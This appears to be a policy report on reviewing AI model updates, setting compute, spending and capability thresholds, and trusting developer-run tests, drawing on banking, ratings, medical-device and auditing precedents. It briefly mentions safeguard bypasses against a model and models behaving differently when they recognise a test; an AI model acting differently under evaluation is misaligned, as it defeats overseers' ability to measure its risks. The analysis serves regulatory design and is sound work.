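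For a time, Anthropic also compared new models against one fixed model. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The word "clearly" left room for judgement, but because the reference model stayed the same, a long run of small improvements would eventually have triggered a report.

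Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, changes to a model's deployment as well as its training could lead to a new assessment. Deployment changes included publishing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a significant feature, provided the change made the earlier assessment out of date. The framework also covered minor updates that unexpectedly made a model much more capable. But someone has to run some tests on a minor update to discover the unexpected abilities that would trigger the full set.

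### One release history under three rules

Whether a new model gets a full review can depend on which earlier model it is compared with, as an example based on Anthropic's 2026 releases shows. Suppose a regulator fully assessed Opus 4.6 in February and gave it a score of 100 for dangerous abilities. A later model gets a full review if it scores more than 10 points above the model it is compared with, and a light review otherwise. The releases in the table are real, but the scores are invented, and the table leaves out several models.

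| Release | Invented score | Review every release | Compare with previous release | Compare with last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 108 | Full | Light (+8) | Light (+8 on Opus 4.6) |
| Fable 5, June | 130 | Full | Full (+22) | Full (+30 on Opus 4.6) |
| Mythos 5, June | 130 | Full | Judgement needed (0) | Judgement needed (0) |
| Fable 5 with new classifier, July | 130 | Full | Light (0) | Light (0) |
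| Fable 5.1, September | 138 | Full | Light (+8) | Light (+8 on Fable 5) |
| Fable 5.2, autumn | 146 | Full | Light (+8) | Full (+16 on Fable 5) |

Reviewing every release requires six full reviews. Comparing each release with its predecessor requires one, and comparing it with the last fully assessed model requires two, not counting Mythos 5. The two comparison rules give different results only for Fable 5.2, which is two 8-point steps above the last fully assessed model. If Anthropic kept improving its models at that pace, the rule based on the previous release would never require another full review, while the other would require one at every second release.

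The outcome also depends on the size of the limit. With a limit of 5 points, both comparison rules would send the same four releases to full review. With a limit of 25, comparison with the previous release would send none of them, even though the score rises from 100 to 146. The other rule would still send Fable 5 to full review.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards and users, so the scores can't show whether Mythos 5 needs its own approval. A regulator could reasonably examine the two together by testing the underlying model with as few safeguards as possible, then judging each product's safeguards and users separately. If the developer later decides to offer Mythos 5 to the public, the regulator should revisit the approval, even though the model would be the same.

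Fable 5's return in July raises the separate question of whether a new safeguard counts as a release. The new classifier blocked more attacks, so a full review would have left the weaker one in use for longer or kept the model offline. A light review would still be useful to check that the classifier hadn't opened a new gap.

A single score can also hide the most important change. Fable 5.1 might be 20 points better at cyberattacks and slightly worse at everything else, for an average gain of 8. If each danger were scored separately, as in the EU code, only the cyber abilities would need full review.

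Comparing an updated model with the last fully assessed one seems the best of the three options for routine use. It avoids most reviews without letting small changes accumulate unnoticed. But it only works if the regulator can still run the last fully assessed model, because tests improve, and a score from February may not be comparable with one from a harder test in November. The developer would therefore have to keep a working copy of that model, with its original safeguards and tools, for as long as later approvals depended on it.

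### Models whose weights keep changing

All these rules assume that a developer finishes one version before offering the next. A model that learned continually from its users would have no obvious moment for a review. Its weights might change every night, and no single change would look important.

The EU's rules partly cover this case. All the versions would count as one model, and its developer would have to assess the risks throughout its life. Signatories to the code also run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example after a certain time or amount of training compute. It's less clear how the duty to finish a full assessment before a "deliberate change" would apply, because the developer deliberately set up the learning process but nobody chose what the model learned on a particular night.

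Testing speed is the main practical obstacle. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. If a model changed every night, the regulator would have assessed a version that was replaced about four weeks before the results arrived.

A regulator could avoid this problem by separating learning from release. The developer would let a private copy learn, save a snapshot every month and offer customers only snapshots that had passed the tests. Each snapshot would go through the comparison in the table, against a fixed reference model. Customers would wait a few weeks for improvements, which is a small loss for most uses.

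If the public version had to keep learning, the regulator would have to approve the learning process, much as the FDA authorizes a change control plan. The approval could limit what data the model learns from and how far its test scores may move. It could also require daily automatic tests and a saved version that the developer can restore within hours. These conditions would work best for known dangers that a quick test can detect. The GPT-4o update is a warning, because positive feedback from users helped push the model towards flattery, and a model that keeps learning from its users would receive that feedback constantly.

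Models that learn separately for each customer would be even harder to review. Ten thousand companies could end up with ten thousand different models, and a regulator could test only a sample. It might do better to require developers to keep dangerous abilities out of the shared model and put the same external safeguards on every copy. A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. If it keeps notes on past conversations, for example, it can treat a user differently after a year. OpenAI found that in some cases the memory feature made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

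## Which thresholds for a model or its developer are hardest to game?

A rule about updates applies only to models and developers that the law covers. Lawmakers usually decide coverage with a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or annual revenue, which gives developers a reason to stay on the side with fewer duties. Regulators sometimes want this effect, as when a developer avoids review by leaving a dangerous ability out of its model. It becomes a problem when a developer can get under the threshold without making its models less dangerous.

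Four tests help to compare thresholds:

1. How closely does the threshold track danger?
2. How much does it cost a developer to get under it without becoming safer?
3. Can an outsider check which side a developer is on?
4. How fast does it go out of date?

California has written similar tests into law. Every year, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions. Under the statute, as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and that others can verify, but the statute doesn't mention evasion.

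### The thresholds in use

Most US thresholds combine a model's training compute with its developer's size. California counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York and Illinois use much the same definitions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold in its June framework. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has two higher tiers based on revenue and spending (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*).

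Two proposals set thresholds that do not depend on compute: a Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, and sample wording by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | No minimum for basic duties; revenue above $500 million a year for the rest |
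| EU, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission designates the model | No minimum |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, measured over 36 months |
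| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, measured over 36 months |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | None | At least $100 million spent in the past year and $5 million on one model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research |

Whether a law joins its thresholds with "and" or "or" matters as much as where it sets them. Suppose it would cost the fictional Tern Labs A to get under a compute threshold and B to get under a size threshold. Tern could escape a law that covers only developers above both thresholds by paying the smaller of A and B, but it would have to pay A + B to escape a law that covers developers above either one. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all apply only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer that never trained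 one would escape them completely, however much it earned or spent.

### Training compute

Training compute is popular with lawmakers partly because developers can estimate it in advance. The usual rule of thumb for the main training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the US threshold.

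Outsiders can't do this calculation for most leading US models, because the companies rarely publish either number. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, cited a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models would reach 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Public estimates had typically been too high.

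The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so California's broad way of counting doesn't bring those models back over the threshold. A commenter on the same page notes that Fable and Mythos may still have exceeded the threshold. Under California's law, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP needs no transparency report, even if its developer also makes bigger ones. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company might not.

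Efficiency gains will make the problem worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It estimates how much extra compute raises capability within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributes the rest of the frontier's improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

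At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so Anthropic's lower threshold would last a little over a year longer. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall in required compute each year. At the fast end, a tenfold drop takes seven months.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The reason for allowing increases is that cheaper computing lets more ordinary companies train large models, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover many that are nowhere near the frontier. But the official would have no way to respond if dangerous models needed less compute.

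Ho and colleagues' figures can also be used to estimate how much capability a developer would lose by shrinking a training run to evade review. On their scale, the best models gain about 0.55 points a year, and multiplying training compute by x adds 0.168 × ln(x) points. If Tern cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶, it would lose about 0.03 points, or three weeks of progress at the frontier. That is less than the 30-day review it might avoid. Halving the run would set it back about eleven weeks. These estimates are rough because the 0.168 comes from only twelve Llama models.

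Tern might not have to give up any capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A limit on training compute also doesn't count the computing power the model uses for each answer.

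Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that lawmakers have to answer when writing a compute rule. Does the total include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to generate training data? If a covered model discovers a better design, is a smaller model built to that design also covered? Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and each answer gives developers another rule to plan around.

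Compute is a worse measure of danger than it once was, but it's still useful as an early warning. A developer knows before training starts that a model will use 10²⁵ FLOP, so having to notify the regulator then would be little burden.

### Measured capability

A threshold based on what a model can do comes closest to what the regulator cares about. It also catches improvements from any source, including better training methods. But it is hard to find a test that stays useful over time and on which developers can't easily lower their models' scores.

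Ho and colleagues' model shows why individual benchmarks wear out. It predicts a model's score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4, an invented value, a year of progress at the frontier raises the score to 90%, and a second year raises it to 99%. After that the benchmark can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

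Putting many benchmarks on one scale lets a regulator replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones and keep the same threshold, provided enough models have taken both. But a single score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests understanding of images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need a separate scale for the ability to carry them out.

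The tests also have a limited range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a group that measures the length of tasks models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. That was near the top of the range METR could measure without new tasks. A threshold of 40 hours would have been unenforceable because nobody could have shown that a model had crossed it.

A safety threshold is easier to game than a leaderboard because the developer wants a low score. The developer can train the model to do badly on the tested topics, test it without useful tools, or stop testing early. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A regulator can reduce that incentive by arranging the tests itself and treating an untested model from a large developer as over the threshold.

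A public benchmark lets developers plan and lets outsiders repeat the measurement. But its questions can end up in training data, and a developer can adjust a model until it scores just below the threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends private benchmarks and continuous adversarial testing because existing benchmarks saturate quickly. A secret test like the NSA's is harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't tell whether it is any good or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

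A regulator could publish the skills tested, the scoring method, the threshold and old questions, and withhold only the current questions. Developers could then practise on the old questions and estimate how their models would score, but they couldn't train on the current ones. A second body with access to the current questions could check a disputed result.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because more efficient training methods lower the loss. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

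Developers could also manipulate pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they support a limit on it as one measure among several.

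A fixed limit on loss would also become outdated quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At the new pace, a limit meant to last a year at the old pace would last about seven weeks.

### The developer's spending or revenue

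Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should cover large developers instead of particular models. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a mistake anywhere in the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug, by contrast, takes years to develop, and what its maker does after releasing it usually doesn't make it riskier.

Much of the risk at an AI company has little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Hundreds of small models working together might do what a single large model could do, even if each is far below a compute threshold. A rule that covers the whole company can address all of these risks.

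A threshold based on the developer also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report major new abilities at regular intervals, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. Under that rule, labeling a new model as a minor update would not change what the company has to report.

One objection to a spending threshold is that a company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none exceeds it. One reply is that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. This reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners. A developer could buy a partly trained model from an unrelated company and do only the final training itself, so each would report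 only part of the cost.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach wouldn't be enough in that case, and say they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, because new risks would appear first in their models.

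The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that a capable developer can spend far less than the biggest spenders. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests.

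Whether a threshold measures spending or revenue matters most for laboratories that have money but few customers. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a laboratory would avoid the heavier duties under California's $500 million revenue test and under the FRONTIER Act, whose "large" tier requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. The Great American AI Act, a separate discussion draft in Congress, would exempt the laboratory entirely because its $50 million revenue minimum applies to every frontier developer. Anthropic's framework would cover the laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year and trained a large enough model.

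A revenue minimum is meant to protect startups. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one to SB 53 in July 2025, it chose $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised the minimum to $500 million. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending protects startups just as well, since few can spend that much.

Spending is harder to hide than compute because accountants, investors and tax officials all look at it. A US company that claims a tax credit for AI research would struggle to tell the AI regulator that it did very little of that research. But a spending threshold would have to put a fair price on computing that an investor supplies free or at a discount. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording also depends on the research having the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable AI, and a company could describe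 the same work as a narrower project.

### What banks do near a size limit

Studies of banks give the best evidence of how firms behave near a size threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed extra duties on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and heavier ones on those above $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below those thresholds slowed their growth after the law passed.

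*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the crowding of banks just below size limits to estimate what regulation cost them. If compliance is expensive, more banks should be willing to stay small to avoid it. The estimated costs were substantial but much lower than the banks had reported. An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning when developers complain about a threshold but don't try to stay below it.

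The measurement period also affects how easily a threshold can be gamed. European Central Bank researchers found that some of the world's largest banks cut back certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measured them to decide how much extra capital the banks needed. California's threshold uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which leaves some room for moving a sale from December to January. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month period leaves less room, because a developer would have to keep its spending down for three years.

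Crowding just below the threshold would probably be a smaller problem for AI. The leading developers spend so much more than $1 billion that they couldn't get below it and stay at the frontier. A developer that actually cut its research to avoid oversight would also probably build weaker models, which would reduce some of the risk. Medium-sized challengers would bear the burden, and they might delay expansion to stay below the threshold, leaving the leaders with less competition.

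Size can still be a poor guide to danger. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion limit to $250 billion for many of the stricter rules. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, the government protected all its deposits because it feared the panic would spread to other banks.

### Labels such as "frontier" and "preview"

A threshold that depends on a label is the easiest to evade, because the developer can change the label without changing the model. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model".

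GPT-4.1 was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at some tasks. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 54.6% of the problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. Less than seven weeks before releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5, although the first version of that card said GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model either. OpenAI was also preparing to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 for software developers.

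OpenAI had a reasonable argument that the risk was low, because its o3 model, which came out with a system card two days after GPT-4.1, was more capable. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some safety results and said that the model did not surpass o3. But OpenAI had no published test for which models counted as "frontier", so outsiders couldn't have predicted which ones would get a card. When GPT-4.1 came out, the public also couldn't yet use o3, the model OpenAI later compared it with.

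The label "experimental" had a similar effect at Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental in March 2025, and the public could use it for about three weeks before Google published a model card, its version of a system card. Google said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

Laws can have the same flaw. Anthropic's framework would require a system card when a developer offers a model for "general access", so a model like Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, would not need one. The framework partly makes up for this by requiring a report every six months on all models the developer serves to outsiders. A simpler trigger would be the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

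### Combinations with the fewest cheap exits

No single threshold passes all four tests. Using several together can remove some of the easy ways to avoid regulation, but the result depends on how the law combines them.

| Combination | Cheapest exit | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP and high revenue (the states' heavier duties) | Stop training just below 10²⁶ | Few developers | Efficient models; rich laboratories with little revenue |
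| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP and high revenue or spending (Anthropic) | Use more efficient training to get below 10²⁵ | Large companies whose models are well behind the frontier | Cheap but capable models; small developers |
| High spending alone (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Share the work with an unrelated company | Large companies whose research produces nothing dangerous | Small developers; foreign companies with unreliable accounts |
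| High spending or high measured capability | Spend less and also hide the model's abilities | The same large companies, and small developers whose harmless models score too high | Models that nobody submits for testing |

The fourth combination leaves developers the fewest easy ways to avoid the thresholds. It would work best if the regulator first used companies' spending over three years, including that of their affiliates, to decide which ones to supervise, and then used capability tests to decide which of their releases need a full review. A large company with a harmless model would have to report and have the model tested, but would not face the longer wait for a full review.

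For smaller developers, the regulator would need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models. It could designate only models that match one already under full review, which would give small companies a definite standard and keep most of them out of full review. The regulator couldn't test every small developer's model, so it would have to choose which ones to test, perhaps starting with the most downloaded open-weight models.

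Someone who privately retrains an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose would escape every combination in the table. A regulator can address that danger only when the original developer is deciding whether to publish the weights.

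## Can test results and paid auditors be relied on for approval?

A capability threshold works only if the test results behind it are honestly produced and informative. The developer usually runs the tests itself or pays someone else to. This affects both case-by-case review and generic standards, because the regulator needs evidence about the model under either.

Regulators in finance and medicine have long relied on evidence of this kind. Credit rating agencies charge the companies whose securities they rate, large banks estimate their own risks, and European device makers hire the firms that certify them. All three arrangements have failed, for different reasons.

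### Credit ratings as a ticket to quick registration

An asset-backed security gives investors a share of the payments on a pool of loans, such as mortgages or car loans. Under "shelf" registration, US issuers can register once and then sell new securities quickly, without SEC staff reviewing each sale beforehand. Until 2014, asset-backed securities qualified only if at least one recognized agency had rated them investment grade, which usually means one of its four highest categories. The rating was an easily checked eligibility criterion for a class approval.

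The weakness was that the issuer chose and paid the rating agency. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how this worked for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the payments from a pool of debts into layers. Investors in the top layer are paid first, so that layer can earn AAA, the highest rating, even if the debts are risky. The banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely rating before they applied. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

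Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the rating agency's own model. On average, the AAA layer was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The adjustments were largest for the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share according to the model, where the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, but the CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

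The agency also rarely met its own published standard for AAA before April 2007. Griffin and Tang estimate that if it had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA layers would have averaged BBB. BBB still counts as investment grade, so even an honest rating could have passed the SEC's test. (The CDOs themselves were mostly private sales that didn't need shelf registration, so the study is evidence about the agencies more than about the SEC's rule.)

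Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for "rating shopping", in which an issuer picks the most generous agency. Among about 28,000 securities, those with a rating from only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, after adjustment for type and date of issue. But more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so this simple kind of shopping can't explain most of the collapse.

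Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that the agencies' models also underestimated how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose a top layer loses money only if two loans both default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are independent and 10% if the loans always default together. Issuers had built many CDOs to suit the same models, so one mistaken assumption affected all of them. If an AI regulator used a single test for every AI model, a flaw in that test could likewise affect every approval, even if nobody cheated.

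### What replaced the ratings

The SEC (2014) dropped the rating requirement and adopted four new conditions for shelf registration:

- The chief executive of the company that sets up the deal must certify the disclosures and the structure of the security.
- If late payments reach a set level and investors vote for a review, a reviewer must check whether the loans match the promises made about them.
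- If nobody buys back a disputed loan within 180 days of a request, the party that made the request can go to mediation or arbitration.
- Regular reports must pass on investors' requests to contact one another.

Issuers must also publish a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale and, for several types of loan, give data on each loan in the pool. The four conditions make a named person responsible for the claims and help investors challenge those claims later, but none requires anyone to find that the security is safe.

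It's hard to tell how well this works for mortgages, because that part of the public market has disappeared. In *Seeking Public Input on RMBS Disclosure and ABS Registration* (2025), the SEC reports that issuers have sold residential mortgage securities only privately since 2013. Public issues of these securities by private companies fell from $746 billion in 2004 to $12 billion in 2008 and $4 billion in 2013, before the SEC adopted the rules on loan data that issuers often blame for the decline.

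Sellers can still avoid the conditions by selling privately, just as AI developers could avoid a rule that covered only public releases by selling to selected customers.

### Bank models that supervisors approved one by one

Firms can also game individual approval. Capital rules require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could calculate the required amount from standard figures or ask to use its own models of how likely borrowers were to default. Supervisors examined each model before approving it. The bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years, and had to validate it every year after approval.

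Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose to use their own models were the largest and made about half of the loans in the sample. Supervisors approved their models in stages, which let the researchers compare two estimates of the same risk.

Suppose two banks lend to the same toolmaker, and each uses a model to estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year. Supervisors have approved the first bank's model for this type of loan, so a lower estimate reduces the capital that the bank needs. The second bank's model is still waiting for approval, so its estimate doesn't affect the bank's capital. Since both banks are estimating the same risk, their estimates should be about the same.

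Banks' risk estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22–29% lower when the estimates affected the capital requirement. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its requirement put the risk at 0.50%, a bank whose estimate did would typically report between 0.36% and 0.39%. For a typical loan, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Yet the banks with lower estimates charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was no lower.

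The estimates were lowest at banks that were short of capital and had the most to gain. The gap between estimates and actual defaults was smaller for the few firms that also had an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. If the capital requirement had reflected actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion for the loans under approved models, an increase of 76%.

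Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a model was approved, and the problem was worse among loans made after the reform. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a supervisor could check a model carefully and still miss a series of favourable choices.

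The study covers one country up to 2012 and doesn't weigh the harm against the benefits of extra lending. But it is strong evidence that expert review of each case isn't enough to prevent dishonest evidence.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor for the results of banks' models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, can't be lower than 72.5% of the result under the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. A bank whose models give €80 billion can still gain by understating its risks, but only until the figure reaches €72.5 billion.

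An AI regulator could set a similar minimum for safeguards. If the fictional Heron 4 got reassuring results on a biology test, Tern Labs might be allowed lighter monitoring, but it would still have to block requests for help with biological weapons. The drawback is that some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need.

### The wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved design. By one estimate, more than 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants (Medical Xpress, 2012). The implants were twice as likely to rupture as rival brands, and 16,426 women had had them removed by September 2013 (Medical Xpress, *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal*, 2013).

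A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and design documents. The documents described an acceptable implant, but PIP was making a different one. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the fraud lasted until 2010 because certifiers always announced their audits in advance and nobody tested the implants in a laboratory.

New EU rules in 2013 required certifiers to make unannounced factory visits and check samples from production. *New Developments in the EU with regard to Medical Devices* describes a further check for products like PIP's, in which the certifier compares the quantity of finished products with the amount of raw material the company bought. A company that had bought too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold would have to explain the difference. Experts from other countries and the European Commission also began to help assess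 the certifiers.

The later Medical Device Regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and makes certifiers rotate their lead auditors, according to TÜV Rheinland's *New Eudamed central database*. That interval may be enough for an implant factory, but a developer could launch a frontier model, update it several times and withdraw it before the first unannounced audit.

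An AI developer could commit this kind of fraud by submitting one model for testing and selling another. A regulator could check for it by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of the approval tests.

### How much an AI test result can show

AI developers can get a flattering test result without making one up, most simply by training on questions like those in the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public benchmark, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The leading models showed little sign of such a drop, so a high score on a public test isn't always misleading.

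Developers can also choose which results to report. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, before launching Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. Meta had also promoted the score of a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the version the public could download ranked much lower.

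In a safety test, the developer would choose the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test by luck. If the developer can run the test five times and report only the lowest score, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though every reported number is true.

Test settings also affect scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 four months later and got about 10%. The two tests used different settings, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing power, so both figures could be accurate. A regulator that approved a model based on tests in one setting would need to know which setting customers were getting.

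Even a careful and honest test gives limited reassurance. If 300 independent attacks on a model's safeguards all fail, a regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But at a success rate of 0.5%, a million attacks by users would still produce 5,000 successes. The 1% figure also holds only if testers try the same kinds of attack as real users. The Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after others had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

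Developers have acknowledged that their tests can fail to establish whether a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that pre-release tests don't reliably predict a model's risks in use.

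These decisions suggest that finding a dangerous ability in a test is good grounds for requiring safeguards, because the model has demonstrated the ability, but that finding nothing is much weaker grounds for removing them. A low score does not prove that a model is safe, whether the score is checked against published criteria or read by a reviewer in a longer report.

California's SB 53 relies on developers to disclose evidence and on government bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports this approach but says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Under the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in September, each AI company hires its own auditor, as polluting factories in Gujarat used to.

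### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

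These safeguards didn't work. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed four things:

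1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors.

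Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Better audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

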